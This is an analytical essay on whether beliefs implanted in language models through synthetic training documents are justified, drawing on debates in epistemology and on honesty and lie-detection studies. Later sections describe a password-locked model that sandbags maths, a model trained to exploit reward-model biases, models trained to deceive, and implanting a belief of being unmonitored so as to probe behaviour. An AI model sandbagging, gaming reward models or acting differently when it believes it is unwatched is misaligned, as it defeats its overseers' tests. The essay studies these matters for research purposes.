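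Srinivasan thinks Radha's belief surely isn't justified. Radha is doing her best and shouldn't be blamed for it, but that gives her an excuse, not a justification. Her belief comes from an illusion that has distorted what other people tell her, her feelings of shame and even her attempts to reason about her situation.

Radha's case has the same structure as Vicki's. Each is the victim of a systematic illusion, believes what her evidence seems to support, and ignores nothing she could have noticed. Srinivasan describes Radha as "envatted in patriarchal ideology". Most people want to say that Vicki is justified, but Srinivasan expects them to say that Radha is not. If the cases are alike, internalists can't rely on the intuition about Vicki without explaining away the one about Radha.

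In an earlier draft, Srinivasan counted mentalism as a form of externalism and so exempted it from the challenge. The published version applies the challenge to mentalism too, because Radha has no hidden mental state that could explain why she would be less justified than someone with all the same conscious mental states.

Srinivasan suggests that the intuitions differ because in a case like Vicki's we ask how well an individual has used what she has, while in a case like Radha's we ask how her beliefs relate to a system whose function is to keep her from the truth. Externalism can answer the second question because it allows justification to depend on a person's surroundings. Srinivasan adds that this explanation is psychological and does not by itself show that externalism is true.

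Srinivasan addresses the objection that politics distorts the judgement about Radha, since it feels wrong to say anything in favour of her belief. She replies with a case that goes against her own politics. Thomas grows up in a community where everyone accepts abortion, but he cannot help believing that it is wrong. Srinivasan asks us to suppose that he is right, and that he believes it because he is sensitive to the moral truth. She thinks that abortion is permissible, but still judges that Thomas would be justified. She also points out that sympathy may affect the traditional cases. A 2013 study by Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar found that more empathetic people were more willing to call the characters in sceptical cases justified.

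Another variation counts against applying the argument too widely. In a note, Srinivasan imagines a woman who falsely believes that she deserves the last slice of cake, because her friends and family all say so and her deliberation supports it. Srinivasan suspects that internalists would be much more willing to call this belief justified. The two women have the same sort of evidence, so the reversed intuition seems to depend on the oppression, not just on the error of everyone around them.

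### Two replies on behalf of internalism

Johnson King (2020), in *Radical Internalism*, shares Srinivasan's political outlook but rejects the comparison with the vat. Vicki seems justified partly because Norma has exactly the same experiences and is right. Radha has no twin who is right, because there is no possible world like hers in which wives deserve beatings. Whether a person deserves to be beaten depends on the other facts about her, so if Radha doesn't deserve it, neither does anyone in exactly her situation.

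Radha's belief is therefore like the implanted claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places, which also has no accurate twin. Srinivasan considers this objection and answers that evidence can support something impossible. Suppose an early chemist carefully tests a contaminated sample of water, and the results suggest that water is not H₂O. The chemist has misleading evidence that water is something other than H₂O, even though it could not have been.

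The answer seems right about evidence, but it doesn't restore the argument for parity, which compares a deceived believer with a twin who gets things right. If there is no such twin, we have to judge Radha's evidence on its own merits.

Johnson King also denies that internalists must give the verdict Srinivasan expects of them. Internalism implies only that Radha's internal duplicates are as justified as she is, which leaves open how justified she is. On Johnson King's own view, people earn justification by doing their "epistemic due diligence". They should look for gaps in their evidence and ask whether their position in society has distorted it. Radha is not very well justified if she has never questioned what she was told, but she is fairly well justified if she has repeatedly examined the arguments and reached the same conclusion each time. Johnson King thinks that calling her belief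 unjustified because of her surroundings treats her as a helpless dupe.

By Johnson King's standard, a language model with one-sided evidence and no habit of inquiry would have little justification, and less than Radha has. A model can't question its sources during training, and a single instruction to check its knowledge, like the one Slocum and colleagues gave their reasoning models, is not a habit of inquiry.

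In *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts all of the intuitions, including the one about Radha, and argues that they are consistent. It looks to the brain in the vat as though it has hands, and a perceptual appearance is some evidence that things are as they appear. Radha has no similar evidence. She has heard people defend a view that implies she deserves to be beaten, but Schwarz denies that hearing people defend a view is, as a general rule, evidence that it is correct.

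Schwarz also questions what the new cases could prove. If they show some internalist theories are wrong, it doesn't follow that externalism is right, because externalism still has trouble with the vat case. If people judge the two cases differently, that itself is some reason to think the cases are not alike.

### What a corpus shares with Radha's case

Schwarz's distinction groups language models trained on text with Radha. The September model has never seemed to see an open bridge. It has only reports, so it doesn't have the kind of justification that Vicki gets from seeming to see a duck.

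It doesn't follow that the model's evidence is as poor as Radha's. Schwarz's objection is strongest against opinions and much weaker against reports. Someone who reports that a bridge has reopened was usually in a position to find out, and would usually have reported something else if it had stayed shut, whereas someone who defends a view about what wives deserve may only be repeating what everyone says. We also rely on other people for dates, distances and the names of capitals, and a rule that made all such beliefs unjustified would be far too strict.

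The bridge reports also lack the feature Srinivasan thinks matters most, because they don't help anyone oppress others. A false date for a bridge is closer to the false belief about the slice of cake. Someone who shares all of Srinivasan's intuitions could still think the September model is justified.

A corpus much closer to Radha's case would consist of the schoolbooks, sermons and newspapers of a community like hers. Suppose a developer trains a model on nothing else, and it says that disobedient wives deserve to be beaten. The model has learned from sincere people who all agree, and whose agreement helps keep women subordinate. No demon or dishonest developer is involved. Srinivasan's and Schwarz's arguments suggest, for different reasons, that the belief is unjustified. By Johnson King's standard, the model deserves less credit than Radha, who at least thought about the question.

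A harder case is a corpus censored by a dictatorship, in which every newspaper reports a good harvest during a famine. The claim about the harvest could have been true, so the model could have an accurate twin in a world where the crops did not fail. The newspapers also report events rather than merely defending a view. Johnson King's first objection and Schwarz's therefore both lose their force, but the lie still serves an oppressive government. If a model trained on those newspapers seems less justified than the September model, the oppression must be the reason, but it is not obvious that oppression affects justification. The model trained on censored newspapers is more dangerous to rely on because its errors all favour the government. That is a reason not to consult it, but it doesn't show that the model responded badly to its training documents.

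Distorted text can also contain few false statements. In another note, Srinivasan discusses a man who believes that his wife is submissive. The belief is true because his treatment of her makes her submissive. On a simple externalist theory the belief may even be justified, and Srinivasan is inclined to accept this as part of what is troubling about oppression. Similarly, text from a country that keeps women out of medical schools could teach a model that nearly all of the country's doctors are men. The belief would be true, and reliably so. But the text might leave out the reason, and a measure that counts only true and false beliefs would not detect the omission.

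### A wholly invented world

All of these corpora are at least about the real world. Suppose instead that a developer generates an entire literature about an invented country called Veldia, including newspapers, textbooks and family letters, and trains a model on nothing else. The model outputs the sentence "Tarn is the capital of Veldia." The belief this expresses looks false because neither place exists, but it is unclear whether the belief is about a real place at all.

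*Content externalism* is the view that a term's meaning depends partly on what the term is connected to outside the person who uses it. A philosopher can accept this view without accepting externalism about justification. Hilary Putnam argued for it in the 1970s with the example of a distant planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes, which the inhabitants call "water", has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows any chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on the other planet may be alike in every way that seems relevant, but her word refers to one liquid and her double's to another.

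In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied the idea to brains that have always been in a vat. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A word refers to a thing only if the speaker has the right kind of causal connection with it.
2. A brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat has no such connection with real vats. Its word "vat" is connected, at most, with the computer's signals or with parts of its program.
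3. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is not thinking that it is in a real vat. If it is thinking anything, it is thinking that it is in the sort of vat that appears in its experience, and it isn't.
4. So the thought "I am a brain in a vat" is false when such a brain has it.

Putnam used this against scepticism, but it also affects the new evil demon problem. If Vicki has always been in the vat, her word "duck" may refer to something in the supercomputer's program. When she thinks there is a duck on the pond, the program may be running the routine her word refers to, and her belief would be true. The second step of the argument against reliabilism, that the processes behind her beliefs are wholly unreliable, would then be false.

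David Chalmers has defended a similar conclusion about simulations in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* and later in *Reality+* (2022). Chalmers argues that people who have always lived in a perfect simulation are not deceived about their surroundings. They have tables and trees, because the simulated objects have the right structure and affect each other in the right ways. These objects are made of bits, much as our own tables turned out to be mostly empty space. An obvious objection is that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Chalmers can reply that it makes simulated people wet in the only sense they have ever given the word. The objection will still appeal to anyone who thinks being wet involves water and not just a pattern of causes and effects.

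This defence probably does not extend to Veldia. A simulated duck keeps swimming when nobody is looking and comes over when somebody throws bread, and the program has to calculate where it is. A finished corpus contains only sentences about ducks, and no facts about any duck that those sentences leave out. The model's word "Tarn" is connected to a writer's invention, as "Hogwarts" is, and someone who mistook the Harry Potter books for history would not gain true beliefs about a school.

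Chalmers's reasoning could apply if the developer first ran a detailed simulation of Veldia and then generated the newspapers from what happened in it. The model's sources would then report events that did take place, at least inside a computer. Two models might learn from identical sets of newspapers, one written as fiction and the other generated from a simulation. The models would be internal duplicates, but only the one whose newspapers came from the simulation would have mostly true beliefs about Veldia.

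General words such as "river" and "copper" raise a separate difficulty, because whoever wrote the invented newspapers used them as ordinary English words and knew what they meant. People routinely rely on other speakers for the meanings of their words. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, because other speakers can tell them apart and she means what they mean. If a model can also inherit meanings from its sources, its belief that copper dissolves in cold water is about real copper, and is false even if every page of the corpus supports it.

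### Why a local implant keeps its ordinary meaning

The September model does not raise these puzzles. Before its developer wrote any false reports, it had learned "bridge", "September" and the name of the town from text by people who used those words in the ordinary way. The reports changed what it believes about the bridge but not what its words refer to, so it has a false belief about the real bridge.

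Slocum and colleagues' 20 million tokens for each claim would make up 0.001 per cent of a pretraining corpus of two trillion tokens, the same share as Alber and colleagues' vaccine misinformation. Fine-tuning affects the model's answers much more than that figure suggests, because it comes last and concentrates on one subject, but it leaves nearly all of the model's uses of the words unchanged.

The position is like that of a person who was put in a vat last night. When she wakes up and thinks there is a duck on the pond, she means what she would have meant yesterday, and she is wrong. Neither Putnam's argument nor Chalmers's defence makes her belief true, because both concern brains that have always been in the vat or the simulation.

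Some of an implanted model's words may refer to nothing. Dr Elena Marconi, who supposedly discovered the Fibonacci effect in financial markets, does not exist, and her name comes only from the synthetic documents. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief about a nonexistent person is false or has no content, but either way it isn't true. The model's belief about how traders place their orders, however, is still about real traders.

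### Reliability in the believer's home world

Reliabilists might also use content externalism to decide where to measure reliability. In *The Epistemological Argument for Content Externalism* (2005), Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer propose *home-world reliabilism*. A believer's home world is the environment, or set of environments, that gives her thoughts their contents. On this view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable in the believer's home world, wherever she is now.

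The proposal covers both vat cases. If a person was kidnapped last night, her home world is the ordinary one, and she is justified because perception is reliable there. If Vicki has always been in the vat, her thoughts get their contents from the vat, and her perception may be reliable about the things she is really thinking of. She is again justified, although she no longer seems to be deceived.

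Home-world reliabilism improves on Goldman's normal worlds because a believer's home world depends on her own history, not on what other people generally believe. Its verdict also doesn't depend on who is speaking, as Sosa's does when he measures reliability in "our actual world".

The September model's home world is the world that its pretraining text was about. If we describe the process as learning from detailed, consistent reports of public events, the process is reliable in that world, so the belief about the bridge is justified. The deceived BRICS model and its accurate twin learned their words from the same texts, so they have the same home world, and it would be odd if the process were reliable there for only one of them. Home-world reliabilism is therefore compatible with parity between these duplicates, and it still connects justification to truth.

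But on home-world reliabilism, a deceived person's belief can still be unjustified. Goldman's astrologer has never left his home environment, and astrology doesn't work there, so his belief is unjustified. Radha is also in her home environment, the one that gave her words their meaning, and what her community tells her about wives is mostly false there. Her belief is therefore unjustified on this view, as Srinivasan holds. Johnson King would object that the view gives her no credit for her efforts.

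Majors and Sawyer say where to measure reliability but not which process to measure, so the generality problem remains. Learning from a fabricator's documents is no more reliable in the September model's home world than anywhere else.

Home-world reliabilism also relies on content externalism to protect victims who have been deceived from the start, but not every thought seems to get its content from the thinker's surroundings. The thought that there are three things nearby may mean the same in the vat as in the park. Suppose a demon has always made a victim miscount, so that nearly all the victim's beliefs about how many things are nearby are false. Counting is unreliable in the victim's home world, so the theory implies that these beliefs are unjustified, even though someone with exactly the same experiences in an ordinary world would be justified in holding them.

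## What the verdicts mean for evaluating models

People who evaluate language models measure whether a model's answers are true, whether it says what it believes, how confident it is and how it reacts to correction, but they seldom ask whether its beliefs are justified. A model with an implanted belief can do well on some of these measures and badly on others, and theories of justification disagree about which of them matter.

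### One answer, scored six ways

Suppose a user asks the 450°F cake model how hot the oven should be for a sponge. The model answers 450°F and gives its confidence as 95 per cent.

The answer fails on *accuracy*, since the usual temperature is 350°F. Only philosophers like Littlejohn and Williamson, who hold that a belief must be knowledge to be justified, would conclude from this error alone that the belief is unjustified.

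The answer does well on *honesty*, which compares what the model says with what it believes. The model gives 450°F in neutral conversations and relies on that figure in practical tasks, so it is saying what it believes. Honesty does not make a belief justified on any theory of justification. Someone who sincerely repeats a claim from her horoscope is honest, but her belief is unjustified.

*Coherence* is how well a belief fits with the believer's other beliefs. The cake model would probably get a mixed score, because its new claims about baking support each other but it may also retain the usual advice, which conflicts with them. Most internalists care about coherence, especially *coherentists*, who think it is what justifies beliefs.

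*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 95 per cent of the time when it is 95 per cent sure, so an evaluator needs many answers to measure calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 baking questions, each with 95 per cent confidence. If it gets ten wrong because of implanted falsehoods and 95 per cent of the other 90 right, about 86 of its answers are right, so it is overconfident.

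For a single answer, an evaluator can use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. The model gives its false 450°F answer with 95 per cent confidence, so it scores 0.95², or about 0.90, where 0 is perfect. The model's accurate twin, in a world where bakers do recommend 450°F, gives the same answer with the same confidence and scores 0.05², or 0.0025. Calibration is therefore closer to what reliabilists care about. An internalist would ask whether 95 per cent is the right level of confidence given the model's evidence.

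An evaluator could measure *response to counter-evidence* by showing the model a baking manual that recommends 350°F. SDF models often change their answers after a web search, but the original model was just as easy to mislead. A useful score would therefore compare how much the model changes its answer in response to a good source and to a bad one. The model's response matters to internalists because the manual is a potential defeater, and to Goldman because of his condition on available processes.

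Models can also encounter counter-evidence during training. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice that it had been inserted to make models believe something false. In another version, they used a longer preamble that identified which parts of the document were false. Both warnings clearly weakened only the egregious beliefs. A person who read 40,000 reports, each labelled as a fabrication, would not be justified in believing them, so the models did poorly by any internalist standard.

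*Reliability of source* is the share of the claims the model learned from its source that are true. It is zero for the false documents about cakes. Process reliabilists care about this measure most, but they must decide what counts as the source, which raises the generality problem again.

| Measure | Score for the 450°F answer | Same score for the accurate twin? | Theory it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
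| Accuracy | Wrong | No | Only theories on which a justified belief must be true |
| Honesty | Honest, if the model believes it | Yes | None |
| Coherence | Probably mixed | Yes | Internalism, especially coherentism |
| Calibration | Overconfident | No | Reliabilism |
| Response to counter-evidence | Often yields to search results, less often to argument | Yes, given the same text | Internalism, and Goldman's condition on defeaters |
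| Reliability of source | Zero for the false documents | No | Process reliabilism |

An evaluator who studies only the model could in principle work out the scores that the twins share. To work out the other three, she also needs to know how people really bake cakes or where the documents came from.

### Telling lies from mistakes

Developers have often reported tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty. To separate the two, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare three things: what a model states (S), what it believes (B) and what is true (T). A model lies if S differs from B and it intends someone to believe S. It is inaccurate if B differs from T. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, and the procedure for each is as follows:

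1. The evaluators give the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass.
2. They ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits the model to. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the evaluators record that the model has no belief. They record evasions separately.
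4. They compare S with B to score honesty, and B with T to score accuracy.

The cake model's B is 450°F, so its ordinary advice is honest but inaccurate. Suppose an oven manufacturer presses it to recommend 350°F in an advertisement, and it does. The model has lied, even though readers get good advice.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 and found that none was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Developers have since replaced these models, but the results show that accuracy and honesty scores can move in opposite directions.

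MASK treats an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently when not under pressure, however the model learned it. A sincere cake model would therefore get the same result as one that had only learned to say "450°F" when asked.

Researchers who build *lie detectors*, methods for classifying a model's statements as lies or honest answers, have to rule out honest mistakes when choosing examples. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the one on SDF, does this mainly by showing that a model answers correctly once the pressure to lie is removed.

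That check doesn't work for one of their models, which they trained to solve maths problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password the model is always worse, so it might believe its wrong answers. They quoted its solutions back to it, still without the password, and it was fairly good at spotting the ones with errors. They also had the model write the user's next message. In that message it rejected its own solution 77 per cent of the time when the solution was wrong, but also 40 per cent of the time when it was right. They call this evidence significant but not definitive.

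Another of their findings suggests a test for the cake model. They trained models on honest answers to questions unrelated to the tests, and the average honesty rate rose from 27 to 52 per cent. The training taught the models nothing about the test questions, so they probably already knew the truth on the questions where they improved. The same training shouldn't change a sincere false belief. If the cake model switched to 350°F after honesty training, we would have reason to doubt that it ever believed 450°F was correct.

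Tests that leave out honest mistakes make it hard to tell whether a lie detector responds to what the model believes or to what is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a 2026 paper, discards every question that the model's ordinary assistant persona gets wrong. This suits its purpose of testing whether detectors can recover knowledge that a model contradicts while playing a role. But the model's beliefs about the remaining questions are all true, so a detector that responded only to whether a statement was true would do as well as one that responded to whether the model believed it.

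Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, worry about the opposite mistake, counting sincere statements as lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green might now believe it, or might say it as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models believed the truth they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One model concludes in its reasoning that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating her words into French, but denies having any information about her gender.

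Three of the four detectors they tried did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The best of the three fell to 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The fourth, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the team had chosen models whose reasoning reveals that they are lying. Fine-tuned detectors have not solved the problem either. In August 2026, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, reported that they barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

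Cooney and colleagues also asked control questions that the models should answer honestly, such as whether the model knows the user's age. The honest answers are also true, so these questions don't test how a detector handles honest mistakes. A model with an implanted false belief could be used to test this, because it says something false while believing it, and a good detector shouldn't call that a lie.

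Detectors do raise false alarms about other kinds of falsehoods. The 2026 paper *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* describes deception probes that often flagged sarcasm, recitation and the statements of characters with limited knowledge, such as a medieval peasant. A model playing a peasant presumably knows more than the peasant, so an implanted belief would be a cleaner test. Researchers would still have to check that the model holds the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that SDF doesn't guarantee this, and that checking an implanted belief requires the same methods as checking any other.

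### Coherence without truth

An evaluator can measure a model's coherence even when there is no fact for the model to be right or wrong about. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained 60 small language models from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which we can read as "comes before" and "comes after". For each model, 15 simulated authors together wrote 100,000 texts. There was no real ranking of the named items for the authors to describe, but each author had a consistent ranking of some of them, and these rankings agreed only in part.

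To find out how strongly a model believed that *a* comes before *b*, Betz and Richardson hid the relation and recorded the probability that the model gave to "before". They then checked whether these degrees of belief fitted together. The probabilities of "*a* before *b*" and "*a* after *b*" should add up to 1. Another check was whether

Bel(*a* before *c*) ≥ Bel(*a* before *b*) × Bel(*b* before *c*)

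If a model is 90 per cent sure that *a* precedes *b* and 80 per cent sure that *b* precedes *c*, it should be at least 72 per cent sure that *a* precedes *c*. Betz and Richardson add this requirement for rankings to the laws of probability, which don't imply it.

After the initial training, the probabilities of opposite claims added up to about 1, but some models broke the ranking rule more than 15 per cent of the time. Each author had been consistent, so the inconsistency came from combining them. The researchers then had each model write texts expressing its strongest beliefs and trained it on them, which reduced the violations.

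The researchers then taught each model a sentence that contradicted something all its authors had agreed on. When the models also kept training on their own texts, they came to accept the new sentence and adjusted related beliefs roughly, though far from perfectly, as probability theory requires. When they trained on the new sentence alone, their beliefs became badly inconsistent.

SDF doesn't include this kind of self-training, but its documents spell out many of a claim's consequences. If the cake model's beliefs about baking fit together, that may be partly because the model that wrote the documents had already inferred what follows from baking at 450°F.

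Betz and Richardson's language is far simpler than English, so their results are only weak evidence of how coherent a modern chatbot is. But similar checks would work on the cake model. An evaluator could ask the model in one conversation how likely it is that bakers recommend 350°F for a sponge, and in another how likely it is that they recommend 450°F instead. If the two probabilities add up to more than 1, the model is incoherent.

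A good score on a coherence test wouldn't show that a model's advice is safe to follow, because a fiction can be as coherent as the truth. It also wouldn't show that the model's beliefs are justified, unless coherentism is right. Beliefs can be coherent even if they were picked at random, as in Sosa's example of a man whose beliefs demons chose by throwing dice.

### True implants as a control

If a score is supposed to measure how well a model handles the information it has, it shouldn't matter whether that information is true. This suggests a control for honesty tests and lie detectors:

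1. Choose pairs of rival claims, one true and one false, that the original model finds about equally likely.
2. Write documents for both claims by the same procedure, with the same number of documents and the same level of detail.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, and check that both beliefs took hold to the same depth.
4. Ask both copies the same questions, and score the answers without telling the scorers which copy learned the truth.
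5. Compare the average scores across many pairs.

Researchers already use parts of this design. Slocum and colleagues implanted true claims alongside false ones to test their probes. Sutradhar and Roger wrote a true counterpart for each of their false claims and included some true claims in training so that the marked slot in the prompt wouldn't signal that what followed was false.

Suppose a lie detector flags 8 of 100 answers from the models that learned the truth and 30 of 100 from the models that learned falsehoods. If all the models said what they believed, all 38 flags are false alarms, and the gap of 22 shows that the detector is picking up something other than lying that tends to accompany false claims. The false claims might fit less well with the model's other knowledge, or the documents that taught them might contain more invented names.

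The gap in the detector's scores also doesn't show that the false beliefs are less justified. If the gap arises because the false claims conflict with what the models already knew, an internalist can cite that conflict, but not the detector's score, as a reason to think the beliefs are less justified. The gap is compatible with the parity claim, since matched models aren't exact duplicates.

If there is no gap, the detector isn't responding to falsehood in claims of this kind. It might still be useless, since a detector that never flags anything has no gap either. The researcher therefore also needs to test it on real lies. A reliabilist can accept the result and still hold that the false beliefs are unjustified because of where the documents came from.

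Even carefully paired claims may differ in ways the researcher hasn't noticed, since a true claim tends to fit with other truths. She could remove this problem by deciding what is true after the training. Suppose she trains one model on documents that say a sign in her building will be green next month, and another on documents that say it will be orange. She then tosses a coin to decide which colour to paint the sign. The result can't have affected either model. If the detector still flags the false beliefs more often over many such pairs, something is wrong with the scoring. If it flags false beliefs more often for ordinary claims but not for the signs, the difference came from how well the ordinary claims fitted the models' other knowledge, or from the documents used to teach them.

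The third step, checking how deep the beliefs are, is probably the hardest. In the public discussion of SDF, one participant proposed a strict test. Researchers would teach a model 100 false claims, train it to tell 50 of them from true ones, and see whether it could identify the other 50. A model that identified them would have some general way of telling its implanted beliefs from the rest, even if it had never used that ability before.

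### Acting on a false belief

Safety researchers also implant false beliefs in a model to see how it behaves. For example, they could implant the belief that nobody is monitoring it, keep monitoring it, and infer from what it does whether it would behave badly if the belief were true.

Whether the belief is justified makes no difference to this inference. A person whom someone has brainwashed into believing that the building is on fire will run for the exit, and we can learn from this how he would behave in a real fire. For a model, the chance of each possible action depends only on its weights and its input:

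P(action) = F(W, x)

If W and x are the same in the real situation as in the test, the model will act the same way. The test therefore requires the two models to be internal duplicates, as the parity claim does, but it doesn't require either model to be justified.

A model trained on false documents saying it is unmonitored is unlikely to have the same weights as a model that really is unmonitored. The latter wouldn't normally have trained on thousands of such documents. It would have inferred this from what it saw, or a user would have told it. SDF also makes a model more likely to bring up the implanted subject and more willing to believe that invented things are real, and either effect could change its behavior.

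The inputs may also differ. If a test scenario contains an implausible company name or an inbox with only four emails, the model may suspect a test regardless of what its training documents said. The model might also stop holding a belief partway through the test if the belief conflicts with what it already knows, so whether its evidence justifies the belief could matter indirectly.

Sutradhar and Roger are cautious about this inference, saying only that the trained model's behaviour "might be representative" of what it would do if the claims in its prompt were true. For claims about the model's own situation, such as whether it is in a test, they don't claim that the model believes them, because it might just be going along with what it was told. In their first attempts to influence whether models suspected a test, putting text in the marked slot did not clearly work better than putting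 the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

Further training can make the inference even harder. Wang and colleagues describe a model that learned from synthetic documents about 52 invented biases in *reward models*, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The developers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it developed a more general tendency to seek high scores from reward models. We can't conclude that learning about the chocolate bias would be enough to make a model add chocolate to recipes, because this model was also trained to do so.

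Implanting true beliefs would also help. A researcher could use SDF to implant in a model the true belief that its messages are logged, then compare its behavior with that of the original model given the same information in an ordinary prompt. If the two behave differently, the difference comes from how the model learned the claim, and she should expect a similar distortion when she implants a false one.

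### What users need and who is responsible

If Vicki told us there was a duck on the pond, her belief might be perfectly justified, but we still shouldn't rely on it. Likewise, an internalist defence of the cake model's belief doesn't help a user who asks for an oven temperature, because she wants her cake to come out well.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that what matters for ethics and safety is how AI systems affect people, whether or not the systems can form justified beliefs. In a note, they connect this with Goldman's reliabilism. On their reading, a system's outputs can count as justified if the system reliably tracks the truth, even if it doesn't understand what truth is.

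One can accept their point about users without accepting reliabilism about the model. An internalist can say that the model responded properly to the evidence it had and that nobody should take its advice about cakes. A user might be justified in trusting the model if it has always been right before and nothing has warned her, but she would still be better off with a more reliable model.

Separating these judgements also helps a developer decide what to fix. If a model lies about oven temperatures, she needs to change how it behaves under pressure. If it is honestly mistaken, she needs better documents, because training it to be honest won't help. With a single score for "truthfulness", she couldn't tell which problem she has.

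Whoever chose the documents is responsible for the bad advice, and excusing the model doesn't make anyone else less responsible. The developer of the cake model knew that the recipes were false. If she lets the public use the model without saying so, she is to blame for the ruined cakes. A company that puts the model in a cookery app without knowing about the documents is more like the nurse with the mislabelled bottle, although we would expect it to have tested the recipes.

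Responsibility is divided differently in other cases. Someone who plants false medical articles in a public collection of text is mainly at fault, but a developer who uses the collection without checking it shares some of the blame. The developers of talkie trained it on text full of outdated claims, but they say so openly, so anyone who takes its medical advice has had fair warning.

### Whether to tell the model

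When Wang, Griffin and colleagues published their post on SDF in 2025, a critic objected that it is a bad idea to deliberately mislead models. The critic argued that doing so would set developers and models against each other, make the models more paranoid and distressed, and not work very well. The critic compared such models to party members in Soviet Russia, who repeated what they read in *Pravda* when the occasion called for it but may not have believed it.

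One of the post's authors replied that the first two worries apply to models that the public uses, not to those that exist only for research, and that even for public models, telling the models that developers have used the technique would remove most of the harm. If a virology professor announced on the first day that the course would contain some false information, to hinder any student who wanted to build a weapon, most people wouldn't feel seriously wronged or stop trusting the professor about other things. On whether the beliefs were brittle, the author pointed out that models told about the technique still couldn't identify which of their beliefs were synthetic.

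The critic doubted that developers could keep research models and public models separate. A good safety test resembles ordinary use as closely as possible, so a model that learns developers lie in tests has reason to suspect lies everywhere. The critic accepted that training data already contains lies and propaganda, but thought it worse for developers to add more, especially in fine-tuning. The critic also included an argument, described as mostly the work of AI models, that fine-tuning is one of the few channels a model can trust. If developers disclosed that they sometimes lie in fine-tuning, the model might come to distrust everything.

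The author conceded some of this. Developers may one day want to make agreements with models, and a model will keep its side of an agreement only if it can believe them. But developers already tell research models many false things during testing, so the author thought they had probably lost those models' trust already. The author was unsure whether developers could still keep the trust of models in ordinary use. A narrower disclosure might have a better chance, saying that the developers had inserted false virology textbooks and no other misleading material.

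The narrower disclosure seems better on internalist grounds, because it casts doubt on the model's beliefs about virology and on almost none of its others. It would also interfere little with the developers' purpose, because knowing that the textbooks are wrong doesn't reveal the right answers. But such a specific disclosure would defeat the purpose of a safety test, because the model would know which belief to ignore.

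Disclosure helps only if models use it, and current models often don't. Slocum and colleagues put notices on the false documents themselves, which was more explicit than anything the author proposed, yet the models still believed most of the claims. A model that learns from text labelled as false may be unable to set it aside as the professor's students could.

The critic's worry about trust doesn't depend on how models handle such notices. If developers are as likely to tell models "this is not a test" during tests as outside them, a model that reasons well should ignore the statement, even when it is true and the developers badly need the model to believe it.
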